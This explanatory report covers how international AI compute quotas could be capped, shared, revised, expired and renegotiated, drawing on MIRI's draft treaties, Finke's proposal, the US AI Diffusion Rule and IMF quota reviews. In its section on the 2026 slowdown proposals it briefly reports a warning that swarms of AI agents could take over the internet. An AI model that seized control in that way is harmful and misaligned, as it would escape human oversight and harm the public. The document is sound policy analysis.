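# Periodic revision, expiry and renegotiation of compute quota allocations

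## What a compute quota is and why it would need revising

A compute quota is the amount of AI computing power that one state may hold or use under an international agreement. "Compute" means the computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. The parties would first agree on a cap, which is the total for all of them, and then divide it into quotas. A party's share is its quota as a percentage of the cap.

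No international compute quota regime exists as of December 2026. States have neither agreed on a total nor divided one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements of various kinds. Diplomacy is at an early stage. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September AI dialogue to find a way of defining urgent safety concerns, which suggests that quotas are still far off. The nearest measures in force are American export controls, which affect how many advanced chips other countries can get, but the United States imposes them unilaterally and they set no agreed total.

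Treaty designers are drawn to compute because it is physical. Inspectors can count chips, which take up space and draw power, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Chips also come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

### How to count compute

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. At full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Half as many chips would finish the same job in 200 days. So a ceiling on hardware makes large jobs slower and limits how many a state can do at once, but it does not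 forbid any particular job.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a quota that only counted chips would make little sense. Analysts instead convert chips into H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A chip twice as fast as an H100 by this measure counts as two H100-equivalents. 8-bit arithmetic uses only eight binary digits for each number, which makes it fast but imprecise, though often precise enough for AI.

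The method of converting compute to H100-equivalents affects the results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a variant that divides each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support (32, 16 or 8 bits) by the H100's 8-bit speed. In its data for March 2025, American systems total 850,000 H100-equivalents and Chinese systems 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. In FLOP per second, the same systems total 9.1 × 10²⁰ and 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of about five to one. The most likely reason for the difference is that fewer of the Chinese chips could gain speed by dropping to 8 bits. In a quota negotiation, the two sides would therefore prefer different units.

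### Thresholds and quotas

Much of the writing on AI agreements concerns thresholds, which differ from quotas. A threshold is a limit that applies equally to every training run or cluster of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. It can be set in FLOP or in FLOP per second. If an agreement forbade any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a rich state could do a hundred runs just under that limit and a poor state none, and both would be in compliance. The world total could keep growing, and nobody would have to decide how much compute each state gets.

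A cap with quotas forces that decision. Suppose three states, A, B and C, together hold all the world's AI chips and agree to cap their compute at 10 million H100-equivalents. The agreement gives A 60% (6 million), B 25% (2.5 million) and C 15% (1.5 million). Once all three have filled their quotas, C can add chips only if A or B gives up part of its allowance or the parties raise the cap.

A real-world cap of ten million H100-equivalents would be strict. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts global capacity at 17.1 million, so owners would have to switch off about two fifths of it.

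Some proposals fall in between. Two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production, which limit only new hardware. A production cap can limit the total without setting each state's share, though someone would still have to allocate the chips.

### Who holds AI compute now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the best current estimate of how AI compute is divided among countries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records and data on domestic chip production. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries together. The gap is not closing, as the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 was 78%, according to the journalist 何 (2026), who reported on the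 same estimate from Taipei in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

The United States would be the incumbent in any real negotiation over compute quotas. If negotiators set shares by current holdings, a method known as grandfathering, the country would start with almost three quarters of the cap.

Other ways of counting give different answers, some very different. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from a dataset of individual AI clusters, that China had a somewhat larger share than the customs records now suggest. A white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, puts China ahead of the United States in "intelligent computing capacity", as cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures electrical capacity instead, and counts 56 gigawatts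 of data centres in the United States at the end of 2026, more than 24 in China and about 31 elsewhere.

| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Data-centre power, end of 2026 | about 50% | about 22% | about 28% | calculated from Everlyn and colleagues |
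| "Intelligent computing capacity" | 31% | 39% | 30% | CAICT, in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* |

The power figures cover data centres in general, so they are weak evidence of who has the best AI chips. The CAICT figure differs greatly from the estimates based on chips and customs data and is a poor guide to who holds advanced hardware, but it may be close to the figure Chinese negotiators would use. Under a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, the difference between a 39% share and a 10% share is 2.9 million, more than State B's whole quota.

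China's compute holdings are hard to measure, even for neutral analysts. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, warn that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Negotiators who wanted to grandfather existing holdings would have to decide whether to count smuggled chips.

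States would also have to decide whose quota each chip counts against. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it may be outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of the leading AI systems do not own the chips they use. A data centre in State C that belongs to a company from State A and serves customers in State B could plausibly fall under any of the three quotas. Everything below assumes the simplest rule, that a chip counts against the quota of the state where it is located.

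### What goes out of date

The cap can become outdated even if every party complies with it. It is presumably meant to keep AI development within bounds that the parties consider safe, but better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the compute required for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, in which case a total of 10 million H100-equivalents that looked cautious at signing could be dangerously high some years later. The parties may also come to think the cap is too tight, if safety methods improve or demand for harmless uses outgrows it.

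Shares go out of date when the parties change relative to one another, because they are based on the economies, populations and chip industries of the year of signing. When a state joins later, all 100% has already been allocated. The distribution of compute can also change quickly. The portion that the five American companies hold rose from 63% to 71% in under two years.

The unit of measurement can also become outdated, which is easier to overlook. An H100-equivalent measures peak speed in one kind of arithmetic, but much of what chips now do depends on other things, such as memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI has built an index that takes these into account. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that, by this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much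 of that work as a year earlier. A cap in H100-equivalents would not count this gain. Parties would also have a reason to fill their quotas with chips that are strong in whatever the unit leaves out, and those with access to the newest designs would be best placed to do so.

Fixing one of these does little to fix the others. If A, B and C doubled their cap to 20 million, every quota would double, but C's share would still be 15%. If they switched to a better unit, the state whose chips' measured compute rose most under the new formula would exceed its limit, even though it had added no hardware and no state's economy had changed.

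### Revision, expiry and renegotiation

An agreement can deal with ageing numbers in several ways, and the differences between them come down largely to who can block a change.

Revision is a change to the cap or the shares under the agreement's own rules, while the agreement stays in force. Suppose the treaty among A, B and C instructs its secretariat to recalculate shares from economic data every ten years. In year ten the secretariat publishes a new table and the table takes effect. State A may dislike the result, but it gave its consent at signing. (Revision rules can also require a vote, and then a large enough minority can stop the change.)

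Expiry, which lawyers also call a sunset, is the end of the whole agreement, or only of its quota table, on a date fixed in advance. If the table expires on the last day of year ten, A's right to 60% ends with it. The parties then need a new table or a default rule that applies if they have agreed on nothing new by the deadline. Without either, they might still owe one another inspections and reports but have no quotas to inspect against.

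In a renegotiation, the parties bargain over new terms, which take effect only if they agree to them. C might ask for 25% in year six, even though no clause entitles it to an increase. If A refuses, C keeps its 15%.

Revision, expiry and renegotiation often occur together. An expiry date usually leads to a renegotiation, and it changes the bargaining because a quota holder can no longer keep its current allocation by refusing to sign a new agreement.

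### Ten years on

Suppose that at signing, the economies of A, B and C were in the same proportions as their shares, 60 to 25 to 15. Ten years later, C's economy has doubled relative to the other two, so the proportions are 60 to 25 to 30. C asks for the shares to be revised to match, under the same cap of 10 million.

| | Quota at signing (H100-equivalents) | Quota after revision (H100-equivalents) | Change |
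|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 6.00 million (60%) | 5.22 million (52.2%) | −0.78 million |
| State B | 2.50 million (25%) | 2.17 million (21.7%) | −0.33 million |
| State C | 1.50 million (15%) | 2.61 million (26.1%) | +1.11 million |

C would gain 1.11 million H100-equivalents, an increase of 74%. Without the revision, it has half as much compute per unit of economic output as A and B, though all three started level. A would lose 13% of its quota. If it has filled the quota, it would have to switch off or give up working chips that data centre owners may have counted on using for years. A would also lose standing, because its compute would go from four times C's at signing to twice C's after the revision. If C's economy kept growing, A could expect the same demand again at the next opportunity.

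The parties could satisfy C without reducing A's or B's quota by raising the cap to 11.5 million and giving C the whole increase. A's quota would stay at 6 million and B's at 2.5 million, while C's would rise to 3 million, which gives the new shares in the table. But the cap would then be 15% higher for reasons unrelated to safety, and A's lead over C would still shrink from 4:1 to 2:1. Raising every quota by the same percentage (an equiproportional increase) would protect A's lead but would not address C's complaint.

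With fixed shares, A can plan its power stations and data centres around 6 million H100-equivalents, B knows the most that A will be allowed to have, and diplomats need not reopen the hardest question in the treaty every few years. But fixed shares also give a lasting advantage to whoever was ahead at signing. C, with a growing economy and a share frozen at 15%, gives up more each year by staying in. At some point it may prefer to leave and build what it can afford, and the cap would then no longer limit the total. Regular revision would give C a reason to stay but A less reason to join, since A would be accepting a limit now in return for a share that the others could later cut.

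## What AI proposals and rules say about changing their limits

Most proposals for international AI agreements set thresholds that apply equally to all states, so they contain no national shares to revise. Some do include rules for changing their thresholds, and a quota treaty would need similar rules for changing its cap. The most detailed rules are in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. MIRI has published two versions of the draft, which give the power to change limits to very different groups of states.

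### MIRI's first draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for existing models, further training above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility, where a new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor it. The drafters call these numbers guesses and expect governments to revise them.

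The agency's Director-General could change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would expire after thirty days unless the 15-member Executive Council approved keeping it. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If it does not reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough, and neither the United States nor China has a veto.

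If the council rejects the change or fails to act, the old threshold comes back. This default limits the agency's power, but it can also undo safety measures. If the Director-General lowered the threshold because smaller training runs had turned out to be dangerous, the higher threshold would return after a month unless the council voted to keep the lower one.

Less urgent changes to limits and definitions also need only a council majority, once the agency's technical staff propose them. The agency can test models that developers train within the limits to judge whether the limits are still low enough, which would give the staff evidence for their proposals.

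Changing the purposes of the articles or the voting rules takes an amendment, which is much harder. A third of the parties must support considering it, and a single objection then defeats it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. One state can therefore block a change to the voting rules but not a change to a limit. Review conferences would meet every three years after the treaty took effect, but the clause that creates them gives them no power to change a limit.

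The treaty has no end date. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula from nuclear arms treaties. During the notice period, it must hand over its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other parties could still take military action against it later if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. If a quota treaty had the same clause, State C could escape its 15% share only by giving up all 1.5 million of its H100-equivalents.

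### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of these arrangements but replaces the council with one that starts with two members, the United States and China, which may add others. The new council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement.

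| | First draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change by the Director-General | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 30 days |
| Who must confirm it | Majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Amending the main text | Any party can block | Consensus of the council |
| Review conferences | Every three years | Every three years |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited |
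| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | The same |

States outside the council lose most of their influence over revision. They can no longer block amendments, and the council need not adopt the ones they recommend. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when few states have to approve a change, and harder to weaken when both leading AI powers must agree.

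A veto that can stop a relaxation of the limits can also stop a tightening. In the first draft, six council members could confirm an emergency cut to the threshold. In the later version, the cut would lapse after a month if either the United States or China refused to confirm it. The drafters may have had little choice. They point out that no agreement is viable without both countries, and neither seems likely to let a majority of other states set its limits.

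The unit also changed between the two versions. The first draft measures a cluster only by its speed. The later one also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, because developers might otherwise spread a banned training run over many small clusters. Parties to a treaty would have had trouble making even this small change if amending the unit required a unanimous vote.

Neither version has a date or a test for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues want them to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest possible conditions but leave the details open. Examples include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) and an AI development project under global monitoring.

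### How a limit should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO members and China have signed a ceiling on training compute, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it. Past treaties offer little help, because none of the arms control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed lists the achievements that would bring it to an end. They mostly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave early.

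| Treaty | Duration | How a party leaves | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
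| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus an extension of up to 5 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Extended in 2021, days before expiry; Russia later suspended participation; now expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

The Washington treaty comes closest to a quota regime. It capped each member's total tonnage of large warships and set Japan's cap at three fifths of the American and British caps. Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty after failing to win parity.

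Finke judges possible conditions for raising a limit by four criteria, given here from most to least important. The first is accuracy, meaning that a condition should be met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. Second, it should preserve sovereignty, because a government whose view of AI changes may cheat if it has no legitimate way out. Third, it should be verifiable, so that all parties can tell whether it has been met. The fourth is precedent, because states will have more confidence in a condition that has worked in earlier treaties.

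These criteria often conflict. Progress in safety research scores well on accuracy, but experts disagree about how to measure it. A condition that no AI accidents occur would be easier to check, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents.

A fixed end date scores high on verifiability and precedent and low on accuracy. Finke objects that developers who were confident that the parties would not renew the agreement could spend its final period preparing for a burst of development. The parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover those preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists could also time their efforts to a known date.

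How much developers could prepare for an agreement's expiry depends on what it limits. If it sets only a training threshold, they could buy chips in advance. A hardware quota would prevent that, at least for developers who had already filled their quota. They could still build power stations and empty data centres, and order chips for delivery the day after expiry.

Finke still recommends a fixed period, with an initial five-year agreement as the first of two stages. During those five years, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree on the conditions. If they could not agree on any, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before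 they adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses that order and puts the limits first because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did.

Finke's plan postpones the hardest decision until the parties should know more, which seems sensible, but it is weak if talks fail. The limit continues only if the parties agree to extend it, so a state could end it by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Under MIRI's drafts, the existing limit stays in place when a state blocks a change.

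The two also disagree about how quickly a party should be able to leave. Finke proposes four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. With a longer notice period, the signatories might still be bound by the limit when the outsider caught up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

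Finke's reasoning depends on countries outside the treaty being a real threat. If every country capable of frontier AI had signed, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause. MIRI's 12-month notice period addresses a different risk, that the departing state would itself build dangerous AI, so it gives the others time to watch that state dismantle its clusters. A quota treaty would face both risks, and a notice period that suits one will be too long or too short for the other.

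### How far apart the starting numbers are

The parties would have to agree on an initial limit before they could revise it, and proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four name a training limit. MIRI proposes 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah et al. propose 10²⁵, and both Aguirre and Miotti et al. propose 10²⁷. On MIRI's assumptions about how efficiently developers use their chips, 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest limit in a little over a day and the highest in about three years.

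Miotti and colleagues also limit computing speed, to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, while Aguirre sets that limit ten times higher, at 10²⁰. Parties that began with a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could cut it tenfold twice, to 10²⁵, and still be ten times above MIRI's limit. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which no technical review would settle.

MIRI's drafts would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips, to slow the algorithmic progress that makes any threshold go out of date. Thresholds would then need revising less often, but the treaty would be much more intrusive.

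Enforcement also limits how far the parties can lower a threshold, because they might have no way to check compliance with the new one. Satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, largely by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no identifying features on the outside. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below what satellites can detect, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and other intelligence.

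### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest any government has come to writing national compute quotas was an American export regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each of the remaining countries, more than a hundred, had a total allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 through 2027.

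The allocation did not depend on population or economic output, so India's was the same as Malta's. It limited a country's future imports, regardless of what the country already owned, and the United States set no limit for itself. In the invented example, this would be as if State A divided compute among the other states.

A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its country's allocation to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Companies that passed American security vetting had separate, larger limits, which rose in steps to about 320,000 per country by the end of 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700, did not count against the national total.

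Under the rule, company limits rose on a published timetable, which let buyers plan, and national allocations could rise through a bilateral deal. Such a deal rewards a country for meeting American security demands and has little to do with whether its share has become outdated.

None of this came into operation. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the main requirements, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

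The rule's timetable ran to the end of 2027, but it lasted four months. The countries with allocations never consented to them and had no say in ending them. The rule is therefore poor evidence of how long negotiated limits would last, though it is a useful example of how to write national limits. A treaty would at least require a new government to give notice before dropping the limits.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

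In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). If that is even roughly right, a review conference every three years is far too slow, and most changes to the limits would have to be made through emergency powers like those in MIRI's drafts.

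Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, but competition discourages them, so the developers' proposals depend on mutual cooperation and some government regulation. A purely voluntary slowdown needs no rules on revision or expiry, because any company can withdraw whenever it wants.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

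Trump repeated his refusal on 26 September, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He was talking about AI cooperation in general, but a leading state like State A could refuse a quota treaty on the same grounds.

With no treaty in prospect, some researchers turned to limits on companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lays out four options, starting with a mandatory but temporary pause on improving the most capable models. Regulators could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute to run existing models. The later options are harder to carry out but better if done well, so the limits would change as regulators became more capable. felipecalerof's Substack post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*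 argues against pauses and for adjustable limits on research compute, which governments could use to gain time when AI reaches critical levels of capability.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) contains the most concrete plan of this kind. Each company would log all its computing jobs, convert them into a common unit and classify them by purpose. It would then publish the breakdown, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. In their illustration, work that makes AI more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. The company could keep all its chips running and use most of the freed compute to serve customers.

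The steps for logging, classifying and disclosing compute include no end date and no procedure for changing the permitted fraction. A fixed fraction allows more compute as the company grows, which weakens the limit. A company that cut its capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its compute would be back at the original amount once its total compute had grown 3.3-fold. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for the world's 8-bit compute, that would take about 15 months. Holding research compute down for longer would require repeatedly lowering the percentage or also capping total compute.

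### No procedure for national shares

None of these proposals and rules contains a procedure for revising national shares. MIRI's first draft divides only the agency's budget by country, borrowing from the UN scale of assessments, a formula states already use to divide costs. The draft has no equivalent for chips because every party faces the same threshold.

The existing procedures would also be hard to extend to shares. State C's request after ten years would take 0.78 million H100-equivalents from A and 0.33 million from B. If a treaty treated shares as a technical detail, as MIRI's first draft treats thresholds, a council majority could move compute from A to C over A's objection, so A would probably never sign. If the shares were in the main text, A could block any change indefinitely. With A and B as the only council members, C would have to persuade two states that would both lose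 compute. Finke's five-year term would give C more leverage, since C could refuse to extend the agreement. But if the talks then failed, the cap would lapse for everyone, and A might be happy to let that happen because it has the most money and chips.

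## IMF quotas: a review every five years that seldom moves shares

Unlike the AI proposals, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has a standing procedure for revising national shares. Each member has a quota in a common pool of money, and the members must review all the quotas at least every five years. They have often used these reviews to raise the total, but have seldom changed anyone's share by much, even as the world economy changed a great deal.

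### What an IMF quota does

The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value follows a basket of major currencies. A member's quota sets how much it must contribute and most of its voting power. It also guides how much the member can borrow and determines how much it receives when the IMF issues new SDRs for members to hold as reserves. These functions can conflict. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) note in *A Challenging Imperative*, a report for Boston University, that the countries most likely to need loans have small quotas and therefore little influence.

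Ethiopia, for example, has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. About 3,007 of those votes come from its quota, at one vote per SDR 100,000. The rest are basic votes, which every member gets in equal number. As a result, Ethiopia has 0.06% of quotas but 0.09% of votes, while the United States has about 17.4% of quotas but 16.5% of votes.

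Governments sometimes hesitate to accept a larger IMF quota because they have to pay for it. A compute quota would only be a permission, and a state that could not afford the chips could leave part of it unused, so no party would need persuading to accept an increase.

### The 2008 formula

The formula that now guides the reviews dates from 2008. It combines four variables, each of them a member's percentage of the total for all members:

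Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is a blend of 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a member's payments to and receipts from other countries. Variability measures how much the member's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which roughly indicates how much it might need to borrow. Reserves are its official holdings of gold and foreign currency.

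The exponent of 0.95 narrows the relative gaps between members. If one member's weighted average is a hundred times another's, the ratio drops to 79 to 1. The IMF then rescales the figures to add up to 100%. For the invented States A, B and C, weighted averages of 60, 25 and 15 would become calculated shares of 58.7%, 25.6% and 15.7%.

Each choice in the formula favours some countries over others. Colodenco and colleagues argue that market exchange rates undervalue developing economies and that the openness variable counts some cross-border flows twice, which helps rich countries. They would raise the weight of GDP to 85%, rely more on purchasing power parity (PPP) and lower the exponent to about 0.90. The lower exponent would reduce a ratio of 100 to 1 between two countries to about 64 to 1.

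Members have to vote on any change in quotas, so the shares the formula produces are one argument among several in the bargaining. Members usually leave existing quotas alone and apply the formula only to part of any increase in the total. The rest typically goes to all members in proportion to their existing quotas, though some of the increase is sometimes reserved for countries that are especially far below their calculated share.

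### An 85% vote and each member's consent

Any change in quotas needs 85% of the total votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block a change on its own. No other single country can, though the euro-area countries can if they vote together. Japan has 6.14% of the votes and China 6.08%.

After the vote, each member must consent to its own new quota. This rule protects the size of a member's quota but not its share. If one member declines an increase that the others accept, its quota stays the same and its share falls.

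If a compute treaty copied the 85% rule and set votes in proportion to quotas, A, with 60%, and B, with 25%, could each block a change. C could not, because A and B together have exactly 85%. But if C's share rose even slightly, C would gain a veto over all later revisions. A and B might then refuse C a small increase that they would have accepted if only chips were at stake. The treaty could avoid this by keeping votes separate from quotas. Colodenco and colleagues suggest that the IMF consider something similar, with one measure for votes on governance and others for access to loans.

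### Sixteen reviews

The IMF has completed 16 general reviews since its creation in 1944, and Colodenco and colleagues count nine that ended in an increase. The other seven created no general pool of new quota, so there was little to redistribute. The reviews since 2000 have mostly ended that way:

| Review | Concluded | Total quotas | Shares | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 2003 | No increase | No change | – |
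| 13th | 2008 | No increase | No change | – |
| 14th | 2010 | Doubled | More than 6 percentage points moved to under-represented members | January 2016 |
| 15th | 2020 | No increase | No change | – |
| 16th | 2023 | Up 50% | No change | Not by mid-October 2026 |

Members can meet their duty to review quotas without changing them. They have also been slow to finish reviews. More than nine years passed between the end of the 14th review and the end of the 15th. In 2006 and 2008, members agreed outside the general reviews to special increases for countries whose quotas had fallen far behind the size of their economies, beginning with China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey.

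The 14th review substantially realigned quotas, raising China's share from about 4% to 6.4% and making it the third-largest member. But it took five years to come into force because the US Congress would not approve it. *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) proposed another six-month extension of the deadline in mid-December 2015, and Congress gave its approval that same week.

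Once enough members have consented to a quota increase, a few late acceptances do little harm. The IMF's *Extension of the Periods for Consent to and Payment of Quota Increase* (2018) shows that the Fund was still keeping offers open under the 14th review, the 2008 reform and the 11th review, which had ended twenty years earlier. Members that accept late go without their larger quotas until they do.

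The 15th review produced no increase. The Bretton Woods Project (2023), a campaign group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, blames the United States for single-handedly blocking quota reform.

### The 50% increase and its deadline

In the 16th review, members found an increase that the United States would vote for. On 15 December 2023, the Board of Governors approved a 50% rise in every quota. This equiproportional increase would raise the total from about SDR 476 billion to about SDR 715 billion and leave shares unchanged. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, had proposed an increase of this kind. Many members would also have supported a realignment of shares, according to a Context.ph report based on the IMF's account of the decision. Colodenco and colleagues call an increase with no redistribution unprecedented in recent IMF history.

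The governors' resolution also required members holding at least 85% of total quotas to consent in writing before any member's quota could rise. By 29 October 2025, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 132 members holding 72.78% of total quotas had consented, including China, Japan, Germany, Russia and Iran. The United States, Italy and Mexico had not.

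American consent matters more than all the other missing consents combined. The United States holds 17.4% of quotas, so its consent alone would have raised the total to about 90%. Without it, the total would have stopped at 82.6% even if every other member had consented. The United States can therefore block an increase either when the administration votes at the IMF or when Congress decides whether to approve the larger quota.

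Members originally had until November 2024 to consent to their quota increases. The IMF extended the deadline by six months that November, then did so three more times. *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (IMF, 2026) gives the latest deadline as 15 November 2026. A month before that date, the IMF still listed the American quota at SDR 82,994 million, its level before the increase. If the Executive Board has since granted another six-month extension, as it usually does, the deadline is now in May 2027.

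The Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of the votes cast, but the increase needs the consent of members with 85% of quotas. Extending the offer is therefore easier than completing the increase. Members expect each deadline to be extended, so the dates in the resolution put little pressure on them.

Borrowed money also limits the harm from delay. The 16th review was supposed to replace some of the credit lines the IMF relies on, and most lenders have extended them in the meantime. In late 2025 six lenders had yet to approve an extension of their bilateral loans, which reduced the Fund's lending capacity by only about 2%. IMF staff described the Fund as adequately resourced. In October 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that the Fund had sufficient resources, and that the administration was still working to win approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges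 IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

A compute treaty could easily reproduce this arrangement by accident. If every quota change needed approval from national legislatures, a government could agree to a revision in good faith and then fail to get it passed. The old quotas would stay in force for years while the other parties waited.

### From a new formula to a set of principles

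When the governors approved the equal increase, they also asked the Executive Board to develop approaches to realigning quota shares by June 2025, including a possible new formula. The Board missed that target. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) reported that the members instead settled for principles to guide later talks, with a new target of spring 2026.

The IMF (2026) published the one-page Diriyah Guiding Principles in April of that year. They contain no new quota formula, though according to the preamble members have agreed to work on one. Under the principles, quota reviews should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the shares of the poorest members, and avoid "excessive change", upwards or downwards, in any member's share in a single review. The principles do not define "excessive". Under the last of the eight, all members should carry out completed reforms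 on time, which looks like a reference to the 16th review.

Finance ministers endorsed the principles the same month. In *Chair's Statement*, their chair, the Saudi finance minister Aljadaan, also looked forward to approvals of the 16th review "with no further delay". The United States was among the members that agreed to this text.

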